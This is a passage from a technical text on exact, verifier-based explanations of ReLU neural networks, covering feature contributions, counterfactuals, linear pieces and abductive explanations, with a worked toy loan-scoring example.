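The second measure needs no threshold. The output range of a feature at a is the difference between the largest and smallest outputs as that feature takes all its admissible values and the others stay fixed. For feature 1, the outputs run from 0 to 0.8, a range of 0.8. For feature 2, they run from −0.8 at x2 = 0 to 1.6 at x2 = 1, a range of 2.4. The constraint x2 ≤ x1 reduces these ranges to 0.4 and 2.0.

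Both measures rank feature 2 first here, but they can disagree. A feature that moves the output by 0.5 after a very small change and then has no further effect ranks high on smallest change and low on range, while the reverse is true of a feature with a gentle slope over a long interval.

When only one feature changes, the input moves along a straight line, which makes both measures much easier to compute than most verification questions are to answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point on a line where the network's linear formula changes. It works through the layers in order. Within a segment where all earlier layers are linear, each unit's sum is also linear, so it crosses zero at most once, and the algorithm cuts the segment at those crossings.

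With x2 = 0.6, ExactLine would cut the line at x1 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.6. The outputs at x1 = 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Because the network is linear between these points, the largest and smallest outputs are among these four values. Finding the smallest change requires solving one linear equation per segment. If the user adds a linear constraint, it shortens the line to be searched.

For l layers of d ReLUs each, the number of segments grows at most in proportion to d^l, which is polynomial in d for fixed l. In practice there are far fewer segments, since most units never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. They also ran it on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, varying the distance to the other aircraft. They found an interval where the network advised a strong left turn,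 between two where it advised a weak left turn. The strong-turn interval did not appear in the sampled plot.

### The worst case over all admissible inputs

Both measures describe a single input. A regulator might instead want to know the most a feature could change the prediction for anyone. This worst-case effect is the largest difference in output between two admissible inputs that differ only in that feature.

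Both inputs are unknown in this question, so the solver needs a system with two copies of the hidden units and the output, one for each input. The copies share variables for the features that stay the same and have separate variables for the feature that changes. The user's constraints apply to both inputs, and the solver maximises the difference between the two outputs.

On the full square, the worst-case effect of feature 1 is 2, between (0, 1) with an output of 0 and (1, 1) with an output of 2. The worst-case effect of feature 2 is 3, between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The constraint x2 ≤ x1 excludes (0, 1), so the worst-case effect of feature 1 falls to 1, between (0, 0) and (1, 0). The worst-case effect of feature 2 is still 3 because (1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the constraint.

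| Measure | x1 | x2 | x1, given x2 ≤ x1 | x2, given x2 ≤ x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-change contribution at a, threshold 0.5 | 2.86 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Output range at a | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Worst-case effect | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Using two copies of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, and relaxing them separately gives poor bounds because it discards information about how close the two inputs are. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) adds a variable for the difference between each unit and its twin. The relaxation can then use the fact that when a ReLU's input sum changes, its output changes in the same direction, if it changes at all, and by no more than the sum does.

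This fact alone proves the worst cases in the example network. If x2 rises by t, the sum in unit 1 rises by t and the sum in unit 2 falls by t. So h1 rises by between 0 and t, h2 falls by between 0 and t, and the output 2·h1 − h2 rises by between 0 and 3t. Raising x2 therefore never lowers the output, for any input. Since t is at most 1, the effect of feature 2 is at most 3, and the network reaches this limit. If x1 rises by t, both sums rise by t, and the output changes by between −t and 2t. Under the constraint, unit 2 is always on, so h2 rises by exactly t and the output changes by between −t and t. These ranges give the table's limits of 2 without the constraint and 1 with it.

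Wang and colleagues consider a slightly different question, in which every feature may move by up to a small δ at once. In their two-input example, the exact limits on the change in output are −0.2 and 0.2. Relaxing the two copies separately gives limits of −2.85 and 1.5, while adding difference variables gives −0.275 and 0.275. At the time, exact methods could not certify networks with more than 64 neurons in a day, while this approximate method handled more than 5,000 neurons in five hours. Solvers have improved since, and exact two-copy queries now use a similar technique. For example, the verifier in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) adds dependencies between the copies to its mixed-integer program.

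Fairness researchers use the same query with a protected feature such as race or gender. If the worst-case effect is below a chosen tolerance, the network gives nearly the same score to any two people who differ only in that feature. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to people who are merely similar and computes an upper bound on the difference in their scores over the whole input space.

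A worst-case value doesn't show how often it occurs. In the example, the output range of feature 2 on the full square is 3·x1, so it reaches 3 only when x1 = 1 and averages 1.5 if x1 is uniformly distributed. *FairQuant* (2024) addresses this by computing the percentage of inputs for which changing the protected feature provably leaves the classification unchanged. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) similarly counts the input regions in which a chosen set of features can significantly change a tree ensemble's output.

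Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, ask how many clearly different scores one person could receive if only the protected features changed. Checking for more than k different scores takes k + 1 copies of the network, which soon requires too much computation. They therefore use the solver only to find pairs and then search randomly around each pair. On a census-income benchmark with 90 combinations of protected features, the highest count was 19 different scores, which only about four of the 2,245 counterexamples reached.

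### When a constraint ties features together

Every figure in the table is computed with the other features held fixed. This is odd if x1 is total debt and x2 is the credit-card part of it. Under the constraint, total debt contributes 0 only because card debt is fixed at 0.6 and total debt cannot fall below it. A real applicant who paid off most of her debts would pay off some of the card debt too.

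Letting x2 take any admissible value is no solution. The output can change by 0.5 because x2 has moved by 1/6, while x1 has barely moved at all. The smallest change in x1 would then be as close to zero as one likes, and its contribution would be infinite. The user needs a rule for how the other features respond. Three possible rules give these results at a, again with a threshold of 0.5:

- Total debt changes, and card debt falls only when it would otherwise exceed the total. The output reaches 0.1 when both are 0.525, so total debt has to fall by 0.275 and contributes about 3.64.
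- Card debt changes, and total debt stays the same. Card debt contributes 6, as before.
- Card debt changes, and all other debt stays the same. Total debt then moves with card debt, the output changes by 4 per unit, and card debt contributes 8.

The second rule describes someone who refinances a card balance with another loan, and the third describes someone who pays it off. Neither is more correct as a statement about the network. The network contains no information about which an applicant will do, so the user has to know or assume it.

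The system can already express such rules. The first sets the new card debt to the smaller of 0.6 and x1, which equals x1 − ReLU(x1 − 0.6), so it adds one ReLU. The third is a linear equation. ExactLine can handle all three because the input still moves along a straight line or a path made of straight segments. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, a person earns $30,000 at age 20 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with age and income both rising steadily in between. Their toy network's approval score stays at zero until she is 23 years and four months old, and the premium it would charge her falls to zero at 26 years and eight months.

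### Shadow prices

An analyst may also want to know how much the constraints matter. Suppose a bank asks for the highest score an applicant with x1 = 0.8 could get if x2 may not exceed 0.7. On the right triangle the output is 3·x2 − 1.2, so the highest score is 0.9. Raising the limit on x2 slightly would raise that score by 3 times as much. This rate of 3 is the constraint's shadow price, or dual value. Economists and engineers use shadow prices to value scarce resources. For instance, *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) uses a shadow price for each device's memory to decide where to send requests.

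A linear-programming solver produces shadow prices as a by-product of proving that it has found the maximum. It multiplies the constraints by suitable numbers, which are the shadow prices, and adds them up, much as a proof checker does to derive a contradiction. Here, multiplying x2 ≤ 0.7 by 3 gives 3·x2 ≤ 2.1, so the output is at most 0.9.

When the only constraint is a limit on one feature, the limit's shadow price is the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The shadow price is more informative when several constraints interact. Suppose the user requires x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4 and x2 ≤ x1. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 2.8, so the output is at most 0.8, which the network reaches at (0.7, 0.7). The shadow price of the limit on the sum is 2, the average of the slopes 1 and 3, because any increase in the limit would be split equally between the two features.

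Shadow prices are local. In the first example, the shadow price of 3 holds until x2 = 0.8, where unit 2 switches off. Beyond that point the output rises by only 2 per unit, or not at all if the user also requires x2 ≤ x1. A shadow price can also be wrong in one direction. In the second example, the constraint x2 ≤ x1 has a shadow price of 1. Tightening it lowers the output by 1 per unit, but relaxing it does not raise the output, because unit 2 switches off exactly at x2 = x1.

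Only linear programs have shadow prices of this kind, but the exact encoding of a network is a mixed-integer program. An analyst can fix the binary variables at the best solution and read the shadow prices from the remaining linear program, as in the examples above. The linear relaxation gives them more quickly but less reliably. With limits computed for x2 between 0 and 1, it gives a maximum of 1.02 instead of 0.9, and a shadow price of 2.6 instead of 3.

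*Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) uses shadow prices to explain neural networks that plan delivery routes and factory schedules one step at a time. The aim is to tell a dispatcher which family of constraints, such as vehicle capacity or delivery windows, accounts for a decision. For each family, the method multiplies the gradient by the feature value for every feature that describes the family, adds up the absolute values, and multiplies the sum by the family's average shadow price. The shadow prices come from a linear relaxation of the routing or scheduling problem, so they measure how tight that problem is and give no exact information about the network.

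To test the method, Afifi sampled small changes to each problem, kept the smallest one that altered the network's decision and left the problem valid, and noted which family it affected most. The table shows how often each method identified the same family.

| Problem | Cases | With shadow prices | Gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with capacities and time windows | 344 | 96.5% | 75.0% |
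| Orienteering (collecting prizes within a travel limit) | 281 | 77.2% | 35.2% |
| Flexible job-shop scheduling | 59 | 100% | 100% |

Afifi had predicted the tie on scheduling, where the family with the highest price also has the largest gradients. The gains on the other two problems are large, but the benchmark is weaker than it looks, because each problem had the same top family in the sampled changes in every configuration Afifi tried. In orienteering, for example, it was always the prizes. A rule that always named that family might also do well, and the paper does not test one. The result also depends on how the prices are combined. On orienteering, summing a family's prices instead of averaging them changed the top family in every case.

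### Nearest counterfactuals

A rejected loan applicant usually cares more about what would have to be different for the bank to approve the loan than about how much each feature contributed. A counterfactual explanation gives an input that would get the other decision, ideally the one closest to the original. The smallest-change contribution is a special case in which only one feature may change.

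Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.3 or less. The applicant at a has a score of 0.6, and her nearest counterfactual depends on how the user measures distance. If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual is (0.8, 0.5), which lowers only x2, by 0.1. If distance is the largest single change, it is (0.725, 0.525), which lowers both features by 0.075. In the debt example, the first means moving some card debt to another loan, and the second means paying some off. For features of different types, *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts a change of category as 1 and averages the results.

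Without constraints, the answer may be useless. If the card debt has to stay at 0.6, a search over the full square finds a counterfactual that cuts total debt to 0.55, which is less than the card debt alone. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, the lowest possible score is 0.4, and the solver proves that no counterfactual exists. In Afifi's experiments, when the sampler ignored feasibility, about 81% of the changed routing problems had negative demands or delivery windows that closed before they opened.

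Other constraints can make the advice more practical, such as requiring that age only increase. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that encodes both the predictor and an isolation forest, a model for detecting outliers, so that the solver avoids counterfactuals unlike anyone in the data. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that users can add causal relations between features in the same way. To give an applicant several options, Mohammadi and colleagues require each new counterfactual to be at least a set distance from the earlier ones, though each extra option takes longer to compute.

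*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced MACE, a search method that repeatedly uses a logic solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. If distance is the sum of the changes, the solver in the example would find none within 0.05, one within 0.1 and none within 0.075. The nearest counterfactual is then between 0.075 and 0.1 away, and each further check halves that range. MACE stops when it reaches the accuracy the user chose, and returns a counterfactual and a lower limit on the distance of any other.

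According to Mohammadi and colleagues, MACE's solver might never finish on networks with as few as 20 neurons. They replaced it with a mixed-integer program. One version starts with a tiny distance and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual, which keeps the limits on the hidden units narrow for as long as possible. Another minimises the distance directly. They compared the second version with DiCE, a gradient-based search method, on networks with two layers of ten neurons and data on income, credit and reoffending. The mixed-integer program was faster and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE found none for 2 of 500 people in the income data.

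On larger networks, DiCE was faster than the exact methods, but its counterfactuals were much further from the original input. The exact methods also had numerical problems on these networks. They sometimes missed a counterfactual or returned one that was too far away, so their guarantees did not fully hold in practice. Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, and *DASH* (2026) points out that solvers can take a long time to prove that a counterfactual is the nearest after finding it. A user who stops the solver early still has a valid counterfactual, though it may not be the nearest.

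The nearest counterfactual usually lies exactly on the threshold, where rounding error can put it on the wrong side. In double precision, the example network's score at (0.8, 0.5) is 0.30000000000000004, so a bank that approves scores up to 0.3 would reject the applicant again. Requiring a score of 0.299 or less avoids this, and x2 then has to fall by only about 0.0003 more.

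## Reading contributions from the network's linear pieces

Within a single linear piece, a network is as easy to interpret as a linear scoring rule. In the right triangle, the example network computes exactly x1 + 3·x2 − 2, so x2 counts three times as much as x1. Several methods compute this local formula and report its coefficients as contributions. This takes almost no computation for one input, but the coefficients hold only inside the piece, so the user also needs to know where the piece ends.

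### The formula and where it holds

Running the network on an input gives the activation pattern, which determines the formula. Suppose a network has two hidden layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, and output weights w. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The slopes are then the product w·D2·W2·D1·W1, and the biases combine into a constant in the same way.

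The example network has one hidden layer, with input weights (1, 1) for unit 1 and (1, −1) for unit 2, and output weights 2 and −1. When both units are on, the slopes are 2·(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3), and the output weight of 2 turns unit 1's bias of −1 into a constant of −2. In the top triangle, unit 2 is off, so the slopes are 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2).

The same calculation turns each hidden unit's sum, even in later layers, into a linear expression in the features, so each unit adds one inequality to the description of the piece. At a, the inequalities are x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, along with the limits on the features.

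Some of these inequalities are usually redundant because, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) points out, a unit's switching line need not touch the piece. To test an inequality, a solver leaves it out and uses a linear program to check whether the others still enforce it. In the right triangle, x2 ≤ 1 is redundant because x2 < x1 and x1 ≤ 1 imply it. x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 are also redundant, which leaves three inequalities, one for each side.

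### One explanation per piece

OpenBox, which Chu and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this to classifiers. For each class, it reports the coefficients of the local formula for that class's score. It also reports the coefficients of the non-redundant inequalities, which show why the input belongs to its piece. OpenBox initially records the formula and region only for activation patterns that occur in the training data, then adds another if a later input falls outside the recorded regions.

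Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on two image classifiers with ten hidden units each. One distinguished ankle boots from bags, and its training images fell into 78 linear pieces, out of 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. The other distinguished coats from pullovers, and its training images fell into 23. On 600 test images per classifier, OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, as the method guarantees. LIME's linear models did not, and some of their predicted probabilities lay outside the range from 0 to 1. In a more informative test, Chu and colleagues zeroed the pixels that each method ranked highest. Zeroing OpenBox's pixels changed the predictions more, which suggests that it had found more influential ones.

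Another claimed advantage of the method is consistency, since all inputs in a piece get the same explanation. This is true by construction, but it matters only if similar inputs share a piece. Only about half of the test images got the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, although LIME's explanations matched even less well. In the example network, the inputs (0.61, 0.6) and (0.59, 0.6) have similar outputs, 0.41 and 0.38, but their slopes are (1, 3) and (2, 2). The slope for x2 is three times the slope for x1 in the first explanation, and the two are equal in the second. Both explanations are correct, because the output changes gradually across the border between the pieces while the slopes jump.

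Training can reduce the number of pieces. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative and sparse, the boot classifier went from 78 pieces to 3 and the coat classifier from 23 to 18, with almost no loss of accuracy. Over 98% of the training images then shared a single piece in each network, so each network is a linear classifier for nearly all of its data. This is why its explanations are so consistent.

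Less restricted networks have many more pieces. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3, which computes the local formula separately for each input. They counted the pieces that the training data reached in networks with one hidden layer of 8 units and networks with three layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. They also measured the share of test inputs in the most crowded piece.

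| Data | Features | Pieces, one layer | Pieces, three layers | Largest share, one layer | Largest share, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 35 | 47% | 27% |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 52 | 19% | 17% |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 1,226 | 13% | 4% |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 1,456 | 67% | 5% |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 1,981 | 11% | 4% |

In the three-layer spam network, the test emails fell into 507 pieces, 235 of which contained no training email. Networks that classified handwritten digits directly from pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 pieces, nearly one per image, so very few images shared an explanation. Putting convolutional layers in front reduced the number to between 3,227 and 6,623. But Re3's explanations then used 128 features computed by those layers, and a user would still need to know how the pixels affect those features.

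Barua and colleagues also ran each method 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the features identically every time, as it must, because it uses no random numbers. The average rank correlation between runs fell as low as 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP, both on the spam data. Getting the same result for the same input is useful, but Re3 can still produce different results for similar inputs.

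### How far an input is from the border

A user who changes an input needs to know how far the formula holds. The distance from the input to a unit's border is the unit's sum divided by the length of its slope vector. At a, this distance is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28 for unit 1 and 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 for unit 2, so any change shorter than 0.14 leaves the slopes at 1 and 3.

Barua and colleagues report such distances for the iris data, with each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The median was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three, and in the three-layer network a tenth of the test flowers were within 0.012 of a border. These figures are doubtful as safety margins because, for units in later layers, the published formula divides by the weights of the unit's own layer and so measures distance between the previous layer's outputs. Dividing by the length of the sum's slope vector with respect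 to the features would give a distance between inputs.

### Slopes, products and ranges

The coefficients also need a common scale. Re3 multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 0.8 for x1 and 1.8 for x2 at a. These products and the constant of −2 add up to the output of 0.6. The products depend on where each feature's zero point is set. If the bank recorded the unused part of a credit limit, 1 − x1, instead of the debt x1, the first contribution would change from 0.8 to −0.2, although the predictions would stay the same.

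In their 2024 conference paper *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini instead multiply each slope by the width of the feature's range, so the result doesn't depend on the feature's units or zero point. If a feature has no natural limits, they use its standard deviation in place of the width. The result is how much the output would change over the feature's full range if the local formula held throughout, which it often doesn't. For x2 at a, the result is 3, while the true output range is 2.4.

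### Dividing the user's range into pieces

Dethise and Canini address the problem of small pieces by analysing every piece in a range that the user defines with linear constraints. They give the mixed-integer encoding to a solver, which finds an input that satisfies the constraints and records its activation pattern. The solver then forbids that pattern and searches again, until no such input is left. For each pattern, the method computes the corresponding piece's formula and corners. Unlike OpenBox, it also finds pieces that contain no data.

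In the example network, the constraint x2 ≤ x1 leaves two linear pieces. If each feature may differ from its value at a by at most 0.1, only one piece remains, and a single formula describes the network throughout that region.

Dethise and Canini applied the method to Pensieve, a neural network that uses 25 inputs to choose the quality of streamed video. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and varied the other two, the length of video in the buffer and the network speed. The resulting map showed that Pensieve never moves to a lower quality when conditions improve. It also showed that Pensieve jumps from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second without choosing the available 1,200. Both findings are exact for every combination of the two inputs, but they may not hold when the other 23 take different values.

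In another test, Dethise and Canini trained a network on a function whose relevant features they knew. In several small regions, the network gave more weight to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. A developer could use a map of these regions to decide where the model needs more training. Analyzing the paper's examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but Dethise and Canini consider the method unsuitable for vision and language models. They also found that a network's size doesn't reliably predict how long the analysis takes.

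Listing every piece is an older idea that researchers are still developing. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts from one piece and explores its neighbours until it has listed them all, while *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) builds the list by adding inequalities layer by layer. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and a user cannot read thousands of formulas.

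Another approach is therefore to summarise the pieces. Dethise and Canini average each feature's weight over all pieces in proportion to their volume. In the example network, the four triangles have equal areas, so the averages over the square are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, they are 0 and 2. The zero is misleading because x1 has weights of 1 in one triangle and −1 in the other, which cancel. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 and 2, which shows that x1 matters but not that its effect changes direction.

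The paper reports a practical test in which two models were retrained using only the features with the largest average weights. Cutting a credit model from 24 features to 12 lowered its test accuracy from 74.0% to 68.4%, and using a single feature gave 68.0%. A wine-quality model's mean squared error rose from 0.437 with 11 features to 0.487 with 5. The test didn't include any other way of choosing features, so it doesn't show that choosing by exact weights works better than other methods.

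Grouping similar formulas loses less information than averaging them. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) treats each piece's slopes and constant as the coordinates of a point, so pieces with similar formulas lie close together and can form clusters. The right triangle becomes (1, 3, −2) and the top triangle (2, 2, −2). A user could then read one typical formula per cluster, though it would no longer be exact for every piece.

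### Adding up slopes along a line

Integrated Gradients also averages over pieces, but only those on the line from a baseline to the input. Standard implementations estimate the average by sampling slopes along the line. ExactLine finds every breakpoint on the line, and the slopes are constant between breakpoints, so sampling is unnecessary. For each segment, Sotoudeh and Thakur multiply the change in each feature by that feature's slope at the midpoint, then add up each feature's results across the segments.

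In the example, the line from (0, 0) to a consists of the points (0.8t, 0.6t), with t running from 0 to 1. The only breakpoint between its ends is at t = 5/7, where the sum in unit 1, 1.4t − 1, reaches zero:

| Segment | Slopes | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 5/7 | (−1, 1) | −20/35 | 15/35 |
| t from 5/7 to 1 | (1, 3) | 8/35 | 18/35 |
| Total | | −12/35, about −0.343 | 33/35, about 0.943 |

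The usual sampling method divides the line into equal steps and takes the slopes at the start of each. With ten steps it gives −0.40 and 0.78, which add up to 0.38 instead of 0.6. Part of the error comes from the first sample, at (0, 0), where the sum in unit 2 is zero and standard software treats the unit as off. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at both ends of each step, gives −0.36 and 0.87.

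Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the error of the usual method on three image classifiers, with a black image as the baseline. As is usually advised, they took enough samples for the attributions to add up to approximately the right total. The average relative errors were still 25%, 24% and 45%. Errors in different features can cancel, so a correct total is weak evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

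Exact computation took an average of about 2,600 gradients per image on the smallest of these networks and 14,100 on the largest. To come within 5% of the exact answer, the usual sampling method needed about 137 and 269 on those two networks, and sampling with the trapezoidal rule needed about 92 and 223, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend exact computation where it is fast enough. Otherwise, they suggest running it on a test set to find out how many samples are needed, then using the trapezoidal rule.

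The attributions still depend on the baseline when there is no sampling error. If the baseline is the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the whole line lies in the right triangle, and the exact attributions are 0.3 for each feature. With the baseline at (0, 0), x1 had a negative attribution and x2 had one of almost 1. The network's output is 0 at both baselines, so the attributions add up to the same total in both cases.

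Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to measure how much slopes change along lines from images to slightly altered copies that the network classified differently. The slopes differed from those at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist such alterations had up to five times fewer segments for the same change in input, so local explanations may hold farther from the original input in these networks.

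### Inequalities as reasons

A list of slopes only indirectly explains why the network made a decision. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the inequalities themselves as the explanation. Their "why" explanation combines the borders of the input's piece with the condition for the decision, then removes redundant conditions. Suppose again that the bank approves scores of 0.3 or less and rejects the applicant at a. The explanation is that x1 + 3·x2 > 2.3, x2 < x1 and x1 ≤ 1. The border x1 + x2 > 1 is redundant because the other conditions imply it.

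The explanation that Woods and colleagues call minimally complete is minimal only as a description of the region. The condition x2 < x1 marks where the formula changes, which may not affect the decision. For example, an applicant at (0.6, 0.7), where x2 > x1, also scores 0.6, and the bank rejects her too.

For "why not" questions, their method first looks for the other decision within the input's own piece. If there is none, it tries the patterns that differ in one unit, then in two, and so on. With x2 fixed at 0.6, every score in the right triangle is at least 0.4. Switching unit 2 off leads to the top triangle, where the bank would approve any x1 up to 0.55. The explanation for the rejection is then that x1 > x2. As with nearest counterfactuals, the search needs to include the user's constraints, since the constraint x2 ≤ x1 rules this answer out. The search also may not find the smallest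 change in the features, because a pattern with more switched units can be closer to the input.

In the worst case, the search goes through all 2^n patterns of n units. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice, but they report no experiments. They compare it with PICE, a 2024 method that finds exact counterfactuals by first listing all the linear pieces. They consider listing every piece generally infeasible, even for small networks. PICE also has a faster version that guarantees only a minimum probability of being right.

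Explanations can also be hard to use because of their length, since they can contain an inequality for every hidden unit, and each inequality can involve every feature. Woods and colleagues suggest listing the corners of the region instead, so that a user can see the lowest and highest value of each feature. This works well for two or three features, but a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners.

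## Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

Explanations built from inequalities get longer as the network grows. A more compact kind lists only features. For example, a loan applicant might learn that her card debt alone determines the bank's decision, whatever else is in her application. Such an explanation doesn't score the features, but a verifier can prove that it holds for every admissible input.

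### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every admissible input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. In symbols, let v be the input to explain and κ(x) the class that the model predicts for x. The set S is sufficient if, for every admissible x:

if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The set of all features always guarantees the prediction, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when their values change and all other features stay fixed. Marques-Silva describes the first as an answer to "why?" and the second as an answer to "why not?". A contrastive explanation resembles a counterfactual, but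 it identifies only which features have to change, not their new values.

His survey illustrates both with four rules for recognising dolphins:

1. If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin.
2. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin.
3. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin.
4. Otherwise, it is a dolphin.

Rule 4 classifies an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 as a dolphin. The only abductive explanation for this prediction is the set {gills, length}. Under these rules, any animal with no gills and a length of 5 is a dolphin, whatever its teeth and beak. There are two contrastive explanations, {gills} and {length}, because adding gills or changing the length to 4 reverses the answer. Rule 2 includes teeth, but they appear in neither kind of explanation because this animal would still be classified as a dolphin if it had more teeth, though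 by a different rule.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A set of features hits an explanation if the two share at least one feature. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every abductive one. If a fixed set misses some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and changing them can change the prediction. Conversely, if fixing a set doesn't guarantee the prediction, the free features can change it, so they include a contrastive explanation that the fixed set misses.

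*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in which fixing feature 1 guarantees the prediction, and so does fixing features 2 and 3 together. The smallest abductive explanation is {1}, while {2, 3} is minimal but larger. The contrastive explanations must then be {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an abductive explanation removes features one at a time:

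1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, in addition to any already freed, and ask the verifier whether some admissible input now gets a different prediction.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one exists, fix the feature again for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set. One pass is enough because if the algorithm cannot free a feature at its turn, it still cannot free it later, when more of the other features can vary. With n features, the algorithm needs n verifier queries instead of a search through 2^n sets.

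In the example network, let the prediction be "F is positive", which holds at a = (0.8, 0.6). On the full square, the algorithm first frees x1 and keeps x2 at 0.6. The output is 0 at x1 = 0.4, so x1 must stay fixed. The algorithm then frees x2 and keeps x1 at 0.8. The output is −0.8 at x2 = 0, so x2 must also stay fixed. The only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}, and the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2}.

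Adding the constraint x2 ≤ x1 changes the first answer, and feature 2 alone now guarantees the prediction. With x2 fixed at 0.6, the output never falls below 0.4, so the algorithm leaves x1 free. If x2 is free as well, the output falls to −1 at (1, 0), so the algorithm fixes x2 again. In the debt example, a card debt of 0.6 guarantees a score of at least 0.4, however large the total debt is. This is why the search for a counterfactual with card debt fixed found nothing when the bank approved scores up to 0.3.

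### Explanations under constraints

Adding a constraint only removes inputs, so every sufficient set stays sufficient. Some smaller sets may also become sufficient, as {x2} did. Marques-Silva's survey lists input constraints as a separate research topic because some inputs that a model would accept can never occur.

Leaving out a true constraint does not invalidate the guarantee, because a proof that covers impossible inputs also covers the possible ones. However, the explanation may include more features than necessary. For instance, a tool that accepts only a range for each feature cannot exclude applicants who are both single and married, so it may keep some features fixed only because of these impossible cases.

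Constraints can also cause an explanation to include features that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses only x2, but x1 always equals x2. Fixing x1 then fixes x2, so {x1} is an abductive explanation. This explanation is correct for the admissible inputs, but it would mislead a developer who took it as a list of the features that the network uses.

The user can also limit how far each feature may move from its actual value, a restriction that most work on images adopts. In the example network, without the constraint x2 ≤ x1, this limit alone produces four different answers for the same input:

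| Largest change allowed in each feature | Abductive explanations for "F is positive" |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.15 | The empty set |
| From 0.15 to just under 0.2 | {x1} and {x2} |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.4 | {x2} |
| 0.4 or more | {x1, x2} |

If the explanation is the empty set, no change to the features within the limit alters the prediction. Explanation sizes therefore mean little without the limit, because an analyst can shorten an explanation by allowing smaller changes.

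### When features cause one another

A constraint specifies which combinations of features can occur, but not what else would change if someone changed one feature, which was the difficulty with total debt and card debt. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) ask the user to supply this information as a causal model. Every feature is a yes-or-no variable, and a rule computes its value from its causes and background factors.

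Their method looks for actual causes, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. An actual cause is a minimal set of features whose change would alter the prediction, if necessary while some other features are held at their actual values. All remaining features are still determined by their rules. Actual causes are similar to contrastive explanations, except that a change in one feature can change others.

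In the paper's example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. She has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so they are one actual cause. Negative cash flow is another, but only if the analysis holds unsecured exposure at its actual value. Otherwise, the causal model gives her unsecured exposure as soon as her cash flow improves, and the bank still classifies her as high risk. The causes are only as plausible as the causal model, and this consequence is hard to believe. It arises because the model's background factors can reverse the result of a rule, as they do for this applicant.

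The only minimal sufficient set for this applicant contains both expenses and cash flow. Strobel and colleagues consider the two separate causes more informative, because the combined set doesn't show that changing either feature alone can change the prediction.

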